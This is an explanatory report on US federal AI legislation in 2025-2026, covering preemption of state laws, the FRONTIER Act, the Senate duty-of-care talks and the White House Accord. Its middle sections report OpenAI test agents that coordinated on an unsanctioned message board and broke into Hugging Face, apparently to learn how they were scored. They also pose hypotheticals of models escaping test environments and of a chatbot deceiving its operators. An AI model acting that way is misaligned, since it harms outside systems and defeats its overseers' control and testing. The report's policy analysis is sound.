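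Blackburn backed out on Monday night, June 30, saying the language had problems. She then joined Cantwell in sponsoring an amendment to remove the entire moratorium. Senators voted on it after four in the morning, during a 27-hour session of amendment votes. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the budget bill, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium.

Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not withdrawn, and that Trump had called it a terrific agreement. Trump had not said so in public. Accounting Today's *Senate strips AI provision from tax bill* reports that advocates had pressed Trump for a statement but got one only from his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

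### What the 99 votes show

Nearly every senator voted to delete the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. This is a recorded vote, the third of the four degrees of support, but it didn't require senators to agree on what should replace the moratorium, or on whether anything should.

Blackburn wanted to protect children and entertainers, and said states had passed laws to do so when Congress could not. Cantwell wanted to preserve state consumer protection laws while Congress worked on a national framework. Other Republicans thought their states already had valuable AI rules or worried about popular internet grants (Axios, *Senate strips AI moratorium*, 2025). Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky had signed a letter with Blackburn opposing the moratorium "for varying reasons" (*Senate drops ai moratorium budget bill*). The amendment's stated purpose was to strike "the section relating to support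 for artificial intelligence" (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360*, 2025), so senators who only disliked spending another $500 million also had a reason to vote for it.

The real margin was probably much smaller than 99 to 1. The amendment needed 51 votes if everyone voted. The 47 Democrats and independents, plus the four Republicans who had publicly opposed the moratorium (Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and Susan Collins of Maine, who cosponsored the amendment), made exactly 51. If Blackburn had kept to her deal and no other Republican had defected, the amendment would have failed on a tie. Once she switched, the remaining Republicans had little to gain by defending an unpopular clause at four in the morning, with a July 4 deadline for the whole budget bill, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

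Blackburn did not object to national rules in general, and she later drafted her own federal AI law, whose full name refers to eliminating "Regulatory Interstate Chaos." It would impose a duty of care on AI developers, legally requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to users (Marsha Blackburn's office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*).

The vote is good evidence for the narrower claim that the Senate would not override state laws without putting anything in their place. The same day, Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media complained that the moratorium offered states' residents "nothing in return at the federal level." Anyone who still wanted an override would have to offer something in return or find a way to avoid another open vote.

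### The defense bill and the president's order

Within days of the vote, Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working on federal preemption of state AI laws. In November 2025, with Trump's encouragement, House Republican leaders tried to add it to the annual defense bill.

Negotiators dropped the override of state AI laws from the defense bill in early December, before the override reached the floor, so no roll call shows how many members supported it. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that some Republicans had wanted a compromise that let states go on protecting children and preventing fraud, and that the White House was considering a weaker version. Trump's opposition to state laws on AI safety, such as New York's RAISE Act, seemed unlikely to soften.

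On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order titled *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so Trump told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with listed laws could lose some of their broadband money, although the Senate had refused five months earlier to tie broadband grants to AI policy.

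The order also told Trump's advisers to draft legislation, and the White House published its recommendations in March 2026. It asked Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI, arguing that development crosses state lines and affects national security. States would keep their general laws, including those that protect children. The White House did not want Congress to create a new AI regulator. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) describes the government's goal as replacing a patchwork of state laws and reducing companies' compliance costs.

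The framework improved on the 2025 moratorium by specifying which laws states could keep. But it offered little to Democrats worried about catastrophic risk, because it placed no binding safety duties on frontier model developers.

### The Obernolte-Trahan draft of June 2026

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat who would back an override of state AI laws before he found Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) says Trahan was moved by Anthropic's Mythos, a model announced in April 2026 that was unusually good at hacking.

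On June 4 they released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that its safety rules would apply to frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They would have to publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious safety incidents. The draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

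Each of these companies would also have to hire a private firm, called an "independent verification organization," to judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license these firms. The draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the center, up from $15 million, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. State attorneys general could help enforce the rules.

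In return, for three years states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. They could still regulate how people use AI and apply general laws, such as those on civil rights and defective products. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. But Roll Call notes that the text made no distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it.

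Bullock calls the draft the best federal plan for frontier AI safety so far, but thinks it would have done more harm than good as written because its override of state laws was too broad. No federal law uses the draft's phrase "specifically regulating," so nobody knows how courts would read it. They might judge a state law by what it does rather than by its stated subject. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court blocked a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. By the same reasoning, a state could not get around the draft by banning the sale of models trained in a way it disliked.

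In the draft, development included training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model was safe enough to deploy. Bullock therefore expects the override would have reached well beyond catastrophic risk. It would almost certainly have blocked part of a Texas law against developing AI with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material. It might also have blocked state laws on children's chatbots, if a company could comply only by changing how it trained the model. Trahan and Obernolte had risked losing the support of child safety advocates with a bill that contained hardly anything about children.

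Bullock also says the draft was a true bipartisan compromise, "which means that everyone hates it." The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the override a "generational mistake," and his group ran advertisements in Trahan's state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts."

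### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

Seven weeks later, on July 23, the same six members introduced the part of the draft on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It narrowed the override and gave the government a way to stop a dangerous model, but it dropped the three-year limit.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish and follow a safety plan | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
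| Who must hire a licensed verifier | The same companies | Only those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending |
| What happens if safeguards are inadequate | Unclear, according to Bullock | The Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict the model if it poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| State laws overridden | Those "specifically regulating the development" of a model | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting |
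| End of the override | After three years | None |

When deploying a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, every developer would have to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks. The companies that must publish a safety plan would also need an independent audit every year to check that they were following it (Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026)). The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the detailed rules.

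Suppose a verifier finds that a model one of the largest companies is using internally keeps escaping its test environment and attacking other computers. If the verifier thinks this poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order to stop the company from using the model, without warning if the danger is too close to allow for it. That order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after reviewing the facts again. Ignoring an order could cost the company $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

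Unlike Romney's bill, the FRONTIER Act would let officials stop a model because it was out of control, even if its developer had never released it. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have produced only a report.

The emergency power would also limit the government. On June 12 the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from everyone. Bullock considers the legal basis questionable and notes that Anthropic got no due process. *The FRONTIER Act* (Lori Trahan's office, 2026) would bar federal officials, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's procedure, which gives the company a hearing and access to a court. That protection could appeal to companies that otherwise dislike regulation.

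The sponsors made different cases for the bill in a release from Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, stressed that it would leave start-ups alone. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation a "four-alarm fire" and said the bill was imperfect but Congress needed something that could pass.

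In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the override would begin at once, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. Under the bill, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, firms would then have to apply, and a verifier could take six months to deliver its first report. Even if everyone met their deadlines, more than a year could pass before a company had a full assessment, and states could not require one of their own in the meantime.

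The group also objected that companies would decide for themselves whether to release a risky model. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but a company that stands to earn billions from the model is not a neutral judge of that. The verifier can disagree, but the government can halt the release on safety grounds only if the danger is imminent.

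The bill went to Guthrie's committee, among others, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending there.

### What an override would take from California

California's S.B. 53 is an example of what states would lose if Congress blocked their AI laws. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter S.B. 1047. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, and requires all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. It also protects employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

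Much of this would carry over into federal law. According to Bullock, the June draft copied some of S.B. 53's disclosure rules almost word for word. Federal rules could also be stronger than California's. Elon Musk's company xAI complies with the California law by publishing a short, general plan, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. Under either federal version, the Commerce Department could set minimum standards for these plans.

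The July federal bill would also cover some companies that the California law mostly exempts. California's main duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue. A new laboratory that has spent $2 billion on AI development and has $100 million in annual revenue would fall below that threshold, but the federal bill would require it to publish a safety plan.

Bullock says the June draft protected only employees who reported a violation of federal law, which leaves out someone who sees a serious danger that no law forbids. The July bill has no whistleblower provision. It probably would not cancel California's whistleblower protections, because protecting an employee from dismissal is different from requiring a developer to disclose, audit or report anything.

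California's greatest loss under the July bill would be the power to tighten its AI rules later. After a disaster, the legislature could not require outside tests of every new frontier model or make developers report more kinds of incident. It could still pass laws to protect minors, and the state's attorney general could sue companies under the federal rules.

The bill's wording leaves some doubt about whether it would displace existing state laws. States could not "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas the bill covers. A lawyer for California could argue that the obligations already in S.B. 53 are not new. The sponsors plainly meant to displace S.B. 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois, since Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at them, but a court would start with the text.

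The clause on incident reporting also seems broader than the sponsors intended. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model," not only catastrophic ones. If a state required developers of medical AI to report dangerous advice about drug doses, a company could argue that the federal law blocked the requirement. This supports Americans for Responsible Innovation's warning that the override could reach ordinary harms to patients and consumers. The sponsors could narrow the clause by adding the word "catastrophic."

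### One national rule or a federal minimum?

The best argument for a single rule is that a company trains one frontier model for the whole country and can't sensibly train a separate version for one state. If a state bans a training method, the company has to give it up everywhere or leave that state, so legislators in California or New York can end up making policy for people who never voted for them. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who cosponsored the bill, wants clear, uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork."

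The predicted patchwork of differing state laws has mostly not appeared in frontier safety so far. Bullock describes the disclosure rules in California, New York and Illinois as substantially identical. CSIS finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that follow the industry's own practice became law. A company can meet most of these requirements with the same documents. That could change as states add other kinds of rules, such as the audits Illinois requires.

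Supporters of a national rule have a stronger point about expertise. Under the Illinois law, AI companies choose and pay their own auditors. Bullock expects auditors to compete by going easy on their customers, and doubts that Illinois has the capacity to police them. A federal agency could write rules on conflicts of interest and take away a bad auditor's license. It could also draw on the intelligence agencies, which a state cannot do.

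But this argument supports a federal law without justifying an override of state laws, because Congress could set a minimum and let states go further. The sponsors would probably defend the override on political grounds. Republicans and AI companies have wanted one since 2025, and they have much less reason to accept federal safety duties without it.

Defenders of state laws point out that three states passed frontier safety laws before Congress passed any. They also argue that if Congress does act, it may not return to the subject for years, which could leave the country stuck with rules designed for the models of 2026. Carson complained that the June draft turned the "current floor" of state law into "a federal ceiling."

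The three-year limit was a good answer to this. If the June draft had become law in January 2027, the override would have ended in January 2030 unless Congress renewed it. States would have had to wait until then, and Bullock thinks the laws they would otherwise pass in those years matter more than the ones they already have. But after that the industry, rather than the states, would have needed a new act of Congress, and Trahan's office said this would force Congress to stay engaged. The July bill lost that advantage. The Commerce Department can still update many of the rules without Congress, but how it uses that power depends on who runs it, and Bullock notes that Lutnick has generally been skeptical about AI safety.

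### Trahan's November revision

On November 19, 2026, sixteen days after Democrats won both chambers, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service).

Preemption had also been an obstacle in the Senate's talks that September. Democrats could now expect to write the next bill as the majority party, so they had less need to compromise on state laws. A bill that set the federal duties as a minimum and left stronger state laws in force would answer the safety groups' main objection. It would also ease the concern about delay, because a state could keep its own audit requirement while the federal system was being set up.

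But such a bill would take away most of what Obernolte had negotiated for. Trump, who has spent more than a year trying to weaken state AI laws, will still be president in 2027. To get the bill past him and a filibuster, Democrats would need Republicans willing to support federal safety rules even if companies still had to follow California's.

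## What happened to the safety bill senators negotiated in September 2026?

The bill stalled before anyone introduced it. In September 2026 John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a law that would require developers of frontier models to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophes, and would let the government block unsafe models. By the end of the month it was unclear whether they could introduce anything before the election, and there is no sign that they had by early December.

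On September 29 President Trump presented an alternative, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six companies promised to police themselves. The companies have since agreed to deadlines, the first on December 31, but face no legal penalty for missing one.

### The break-in and the warnings

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. The evaluator METR later found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. For senators, this was closer to a loss of control than anything they could cite before, because the agents were not working for a criminal or a foreign government.

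Even so, Congress did not act quickly. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Cruz cancelled a markup of AI legislation he had scheduled for before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

The mood changed in the second week of September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he had resigned, partly because the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the same company, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10% (Reuters, *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules*, 2026).

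Their statements are evidence of what some well-informed people believe, but neither man offered a new experiment, and others at the same companies may disagree. The two men were also talking about different periods, Coxon's ending around 2030 and Hubinger's around 2036. But Coxon was harder to dismiss than an executive. Skeptics had long suspected that companies predict doom to advertise their products, and Coxon had just quit his job, so he had no product to advertise.

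Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, responded that "Washington needs to wake up and take this seriously." Cruz pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks" on the talk show *The View*. In the House, Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked Speaker Mike Johnson to call a special session on AI. Solender reported that Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, were founding a caucus for small AI businesses that would also start work on a federal framework. On September 14, AI-related stocks fell worldwide after the leaders of some of the largest companies called for slower development.

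### What the draft would have required

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. The senators had published no text by September 14. Most of what is known about the draft comes from Senate aides and lobbyists who described it anonymously to Reuters while it was still changing.

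*US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the bill would have created a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models. They would have had to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Romney's bill would have required companies to run a particular evaluation before release, whereas a duty of care lets a company choose its method and is used afterwards to judge whether the company was careful enough.

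The commerce secretary would have judged that first. Three days after her first report, Rozen added in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) that senators were debating whether the secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. The secretary could also have sent government auditors to test a company's products. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable."

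Suppose a company is about to release a model that can plan laboratory experiments. The secretary asks what the company has done to stop a novice from using the model to make a pathogen, and the company sends its test results and a description of its filters. If the secretary has doubts, government auditors test the model. They might get past the filters in an afternoon, and the government could then block the release.

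The company could fight that decision in federal court, but the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. If an official can block a model and the company has to sue, the model stays off the market until a judge rules. If the official has to persuade a judge first, the company might release the model while the case is pending. Rozen's sources spoke of companies challenging a decision the government had already made, which suggests that an official could block a model without going to a judge first.

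The reports also don't mention whether victims could sue a developer that had breached its duty. If they could not, enforcement would have depended entirely on the commerce secretary's willingness to act.

In return for these rules, states would have lost the power to enforce their own laws on certain risks from AI models. One aide gave the example of someone using AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. The restriction was far narrower than the moratorium the Senate had voted down 99 to 1, but it would probably have overridden at least part of California's S.B. 53.

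### Which catastrophes, and whose tests?

Cruz wrote on X that he was working with Klobuchar and Thune on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats." If that phrase described the draft's whole scope, OpenAI would have had no new duty to prevent the July break-in, which had alarmed Congress but involved neither kind of threat. Klobuchar spoke more broadly of "the greatest risks posed by AI models."

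Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, wanted the law to cover sophisticated cyberattacks as well. That change might have brought in some models that attack computers without being told to, because testers can measure hacking skill without knowing whether a person or the model will decide to use it. None of the senators Reuters quoted mentioned loss of control by name.

A longer list of risks would have had a drawback for Democrats if the override covered the same risks as the duty of care, because states would have lost the power to regulate each danger that Cantwell added to the federal law. Her best outcome was a broad duty with no override, which Republicans had little reason to offer.

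Senators also disagreed about who should run the tests, which Stan described as the main fight. Cantwell wanted scientists at the Energy Department's national laboratories to examine the most powerful models. The reported draft instead relied on the commerce secretary, whose department has its own AI safety researchers and answers to Cruz's committee.

Whether testing was mandatory probably mattered more than which department oversaw it. According to Reuters, the draft would have allowed the commerce secretary to send auditors but not required it. Cantwell wanted the law to require testing, and Klobuchar also said developers should have to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Under the draft, a president who thinks the danger is a hoax could appoint a commerce secretary who never sends auditors. A mandatory test would be harder to avoid, though an administration could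 still run it badly.

In early October Cantwell published her own framework for catastrophic risks. The same day, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Cantwell's framework was a bad sign for the talks because she was the senior Democrat on her committee and was now promoting a different plan. Thune could have taken a bill to the floor without going through the committee, but he would still have needed Democratic votes to reach 60.

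### A separate bill on disclosure

On September 24, four other senators presented a more modest bill on transparency. They were the Democrats Chris Coons of Delaware and Brian Schatz of Hawaii and the Republicans Katie Britt of Alabama and James Lankford of Oklahoma. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that the bill would require certain AI companies to make disclosures and would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the government's consumer protection agency, enforce the requirement.

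The FTC can already act against a company that deceives the public. If a developer promises to test every model for help with biological weapons and then skips the test, the agency may have a case. Developers can avoid that risk by promising nothing. Mandatory disclosure would remove that advantage without requiring senators to agree on what "reasonable" means or who should test models.

The value of the senators' bill would depend on how specific the disclosures had to be, because a company can comply with a disclosure rule and still tell the public very little. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic, in the leaked prospectus for its stock market listing, warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Readers can't learn from that warning which model is dangerous or what the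 company has done about it.

The bill has sponsors from both parties, so it reached the second of the four degrees of support, which the Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft apparently did not. But it would have let a company release a dangerous model after describing it accurately.

### The calendar and the speaker

The senators started too late to finish before the November 3 election. According to Rozen, the Senate expected to be in Washington for only three weeks before then, and the House for one. A determined filibuster could have used up about two of the Senate's three weeks. The House planned to leave at the end of the week of September 14, when the senators still had no text they were willing to publish.

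Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards. They accepted that people might disagree about how to regulate AI, but wrote, "We cannot disagree about the imperative for Congress to act" (CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). At least one Republican, Luna, made a similar request by calling for a special session.

Johnson had already told CNN on September 13 that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules, and he signaled that the House would leave on schedule. Because the speaker largely controls the House floor, no representative had to vote against AI safety. His refusal probably also affected the Senate, where Republicans would have annoyed the president and some donors by voting for a bill they knew the House would not take up for at least seven weeks.

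By the time Congress returned after the election, Democrats had won both chambers and had even less reason to accept an override of state laws.

### Trump's objection

On September 10, while other politicians were reacting to Coxon and Hubinger, Trump said he was not concerned. Four days later he published the post in which he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX." He grouped the warnings with the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, and wrote that President Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way.

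Trump also said that day the government already had adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies. Rozen took this as an indication that Trump would not sign new rules. If he vetoed the bill, its supporters would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

The claim about existing tools is more serious than the claim about a hoax. The government can sometimes stop a model without a new law, and in June the administration had used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. But export controls are meant to regulate foreigners' access, and no general federal law required a developer to show officials a frontier model before releasing it. Prosecutors can charge people with hacking, but only after the damage is done, and those charges fit badly when no human chose the target. The Senate draft would have dealt directly with the lack of a pre-release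 requirement and given companies a clear way to challenge the government's decision.

Thune disagreed with the president, telling reporters on the day of Trump's post that Congress could safely add some guardrails. That made the Senate's most powerful Republican a supporter in principle, but didn't commit him to using one of his three remaining weeks on a bill that the speaker would ignore and the president would probably veto.

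### Objections to the draft itself

The reported draft would not have satisfied the safety groups that wrote to Senate leaders on September 16. A duty of care is binding, as they had asked, but if no official defines "reasonable," a company can point to what its competitors do and call that reasonable. The draft also made government testing optional and would have restricted the states, contrary to the groups' other demands.

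A company could object to the word "reasonable" for the opposite reason. If nobody knows what counts as reasonable, a developer can spend a year and a great deal of money on a model and learn only at the end that the commerce secretary is not satisfied. A vague standard combined with a power to block releases might work like a license with unpublished conditions.

Courts routinely apply vague duties, such as a surgeon's duty to take reasonable care, because judges have worked out what they involve over many thousands of cases. There are no such cases for AI catastrophes, so judges reviewing a blocked model would have little to go on except the testimony of experts, many of whom work for the companies. The senators could have reduced this problem by having the Commerce Department publish minimum standards. Companies would then know what they had to do, and safety groups would have a rule to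 cite.

### The White House Accord

Trump's alternative was a one-page accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed at the White House on September 29. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Basu reported that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump compared it to "a constitution" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing."

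That same day he signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official federal usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). He also asked Congress to write the new term into law. The change makes the debate harder to follow because, under the new terminology, the ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar had introduced six days earlier sounds like a ban on all AI.

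The accord set no dates. On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). It would have 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, and part of its job was to prevent "overregulation," according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). The FTC chairman would also be in charge of enforcing the senators' disclosure bill if it became law.

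The task force met the six companies on December 3 and agreed on a timetable, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set out. By December 31, 2026, each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models
- hire an external auditor
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls

By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance, a weaker promise than the others.

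The technical controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Such access describes the July break-in quite well, so these controls in the voluntary accord address it more directly than a bill limited to biological and nuclear threats would have.

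| | Senate draft, as reported in mid-September | White House Accord, with its December deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of the most advanced models | The six companies that signed |
| What they must do | Take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic risks | Set their own minimum standards for safety controls |
| Who checks | The commerce secretary, who could send government auditors | An internal team, an auditor the company hires and a committee of its board |
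| If a model is unsafe | The government could block its release, and the company could go to court | No stated consequence |
| State laws | Overridden on certain risks | Unaffected |
| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary |

If an auditor found in March 2027 that a company's newest model kept trying to reach computers outside its test environment, the auditor would tell the company under the accord. The board committee could insist on a fix, or the company could decide that the finding was minor and release the model anyway. It could also hire a more agreeable auditor the following year. Under the Senate draft, if it covered such behavior, the commerce secretary could have demanded an explanation, ordered a separate test and tried to block the release.

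The difference shrinks if the secretary doesn't want to act, because both systems would then rely mostly on the company's own judgment, as they would under an administration that favors self-regulation. The Senate draft would still have mattered, because the next president could have used the powers it granted without asking Congress.

On the day the companies signed, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report was new evidence against relying on companies' judgment. An internal safety team, the first item on the December list, can't do much if executives ignore it. External auditors and board committees are supposed to help with this problem, but Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The timetable also doesn't require their findings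 to be published.

### Did the accord ease the pressure for a law?

The Senate bill was already in trouble before the accord. Trump and Johnson had made their opposition clear two weeks earlier, and the senators were divided over testing and state laws. The accord gave reluctant Republicans an answer when asked what they were doing about AI. David Sacks used it that way almost immediately, saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

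Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed the accord, but told reporters it was only "a start." There is some support for that view in the text. It refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations," and the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The accord could be the first half of Thom Tillis's plan, in which Congress would turn some of the industry's own rules into law.

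It may also solve a problem raised by critics of the FRONTIER Act, who said it would take years to develop a market of firms able to audit frontier models. If six of the industry's richest companies each hire an auditor by the end of December, that market will have its first customers, and a later law could build on the auditors' experience. But these auditors will be used to working for the companies that chose them. Congress would have to change who selects them and who sees their reports, and companies would probably resist both changes more than the audits themselves.

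So far the accord has served more as an excuse for inaction than as preparation for a law. The White House has written no rule that a company could break, and it told the task force running the accord to guard against overregulation. The task force's report on risks is due around the start of February 2027, about a month after the new Congress convenes. By then, senators should be able to find out whether each company has hired an auditor, but they may have no way to learn what the auditors have found.

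## What has become law, and why so little?

Since 2023 Congress has passed one prominent standalone law on AI, the Take It Down Act, and has written instructions about AI into the annual defense acts. None of these measures requires a company to test a frontier model before releasing it, or gives the government a way to block an unsafe one. In early December 2026 Congress was about to vote on limiting AI chip sales to China, a year after a similar measure had failed.

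AI bills do not seem to have failed more often than other bills. The ones that became law also had opponents, but those opponents could not stop them.

### The Take It Down Act

Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, who spent September 2026 negotiating over catastrophic risk, had already passed a law together. Their Take It Down Act bans publishing, or threatening to publish, intimate images of people without their consent. Websites must remove an image within 48 hours and take steps to delete copies, according to PBS's *Trump signs Take It Down Act*. The Senate approved the bill by unanimous consent in February 2025, and the House passed it in April by 409 votes to 2. Both votes against came from Republicans, according to CBS News' *House passes "Take it Down Act"*.

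If a student uses an AI tool to make a fake nude picture of a classmate and posts it, a prosecutor can charge the student, and the classmate can make the website take the picture down within two days. Neither part of the law places duties on the company that built the tool or requires anyone to examine its model. The act deals with what one person does to another, using a kind of image that many states had already banned, and does not address catastrophic risk.

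Free speech and digital rights groups criticized the bill but persuaded almost nobody in Congress. They argued that websites would have a reason to remove some lawful images too, because they have two days to judge a complaint and can be penalized only for leaving an image up.

The act's earlier history matters more for understanding why bills fail. In the previous Congress, the same bill passed the Commerce Committee and then the full Senate unanimously but never reached the House floor, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Applauds Presidential Signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act*. In March 2025, Cruz and the bill's main House sponsor, Florida Republican Maria Elvira Salazar, held a roundtable where victims spoke to First Lady Melania Trump, who urged the House to act. President Trump told Congress he looked forward to signing the bill, and he signed it on May 19.

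### AI in the defense acts

The defense act for fiscal year 2026 became law on December 18, 2025. The Senate had approved its version in October by 77 votes to 20, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). Those 77 senators were voting on military policy as a whole, so the count is weak evidence of their views on AI.

The act contains the most direct language on advanced AI that Congress has enacted. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, the legal website Lawfare, and the AI law database AGORA, including its *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*.

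| Section | What it requires | Does it touch catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | A Defense Department policy on the cybersecurity of its AI systems | Slightly, by making military systems harder to hack |
| 1513 | Cyber and physical security standards that become conditions of relevant defense contracts | Partly, because the standards could make a supplier's model harder to steal or sabotage |
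| 1533 | A team to write standards and testing procedures for the AI models the department develops or buys | Partly, but only for the department's own systems |
| 1534 | A task force to create isolated computing environments for military AI experiments | Slightly |
| 1535 | A committee of senior officials to study where advanced AI is heading and what risks it brings | Yes, but only through study |
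| 6601 | National Security Agency guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states | Yes, but as guidance |

Section 1535 is the provision closest to Hawley and Blumenthal's concerns. It created the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, whose subjects include artificial general intelligence, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). The law required the Secretary of Defense to set up the committee by April 1, 2026. The committee must meet every quarter and report to Congress by January 31, 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*.

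The committee's job overlaps with the plan that Hawley and Blumenthal want from the Energy Department, since Congress would learn from both how AI might develop. But the committee focuses mainly on how the military and its adversaries will use AI. It cannot demand a company's model weights or make anyone delay a release, and it has no duty to recommend rules for civilian companies.

The Secretary also has to set up the assessment team. The team must assess the department's major AI systems by 2028 and disband by 2030, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*. If the team finds that a chatbot deceives its operators, the Pentagon can decline to buy it, but the company can still sell it to everyone else.

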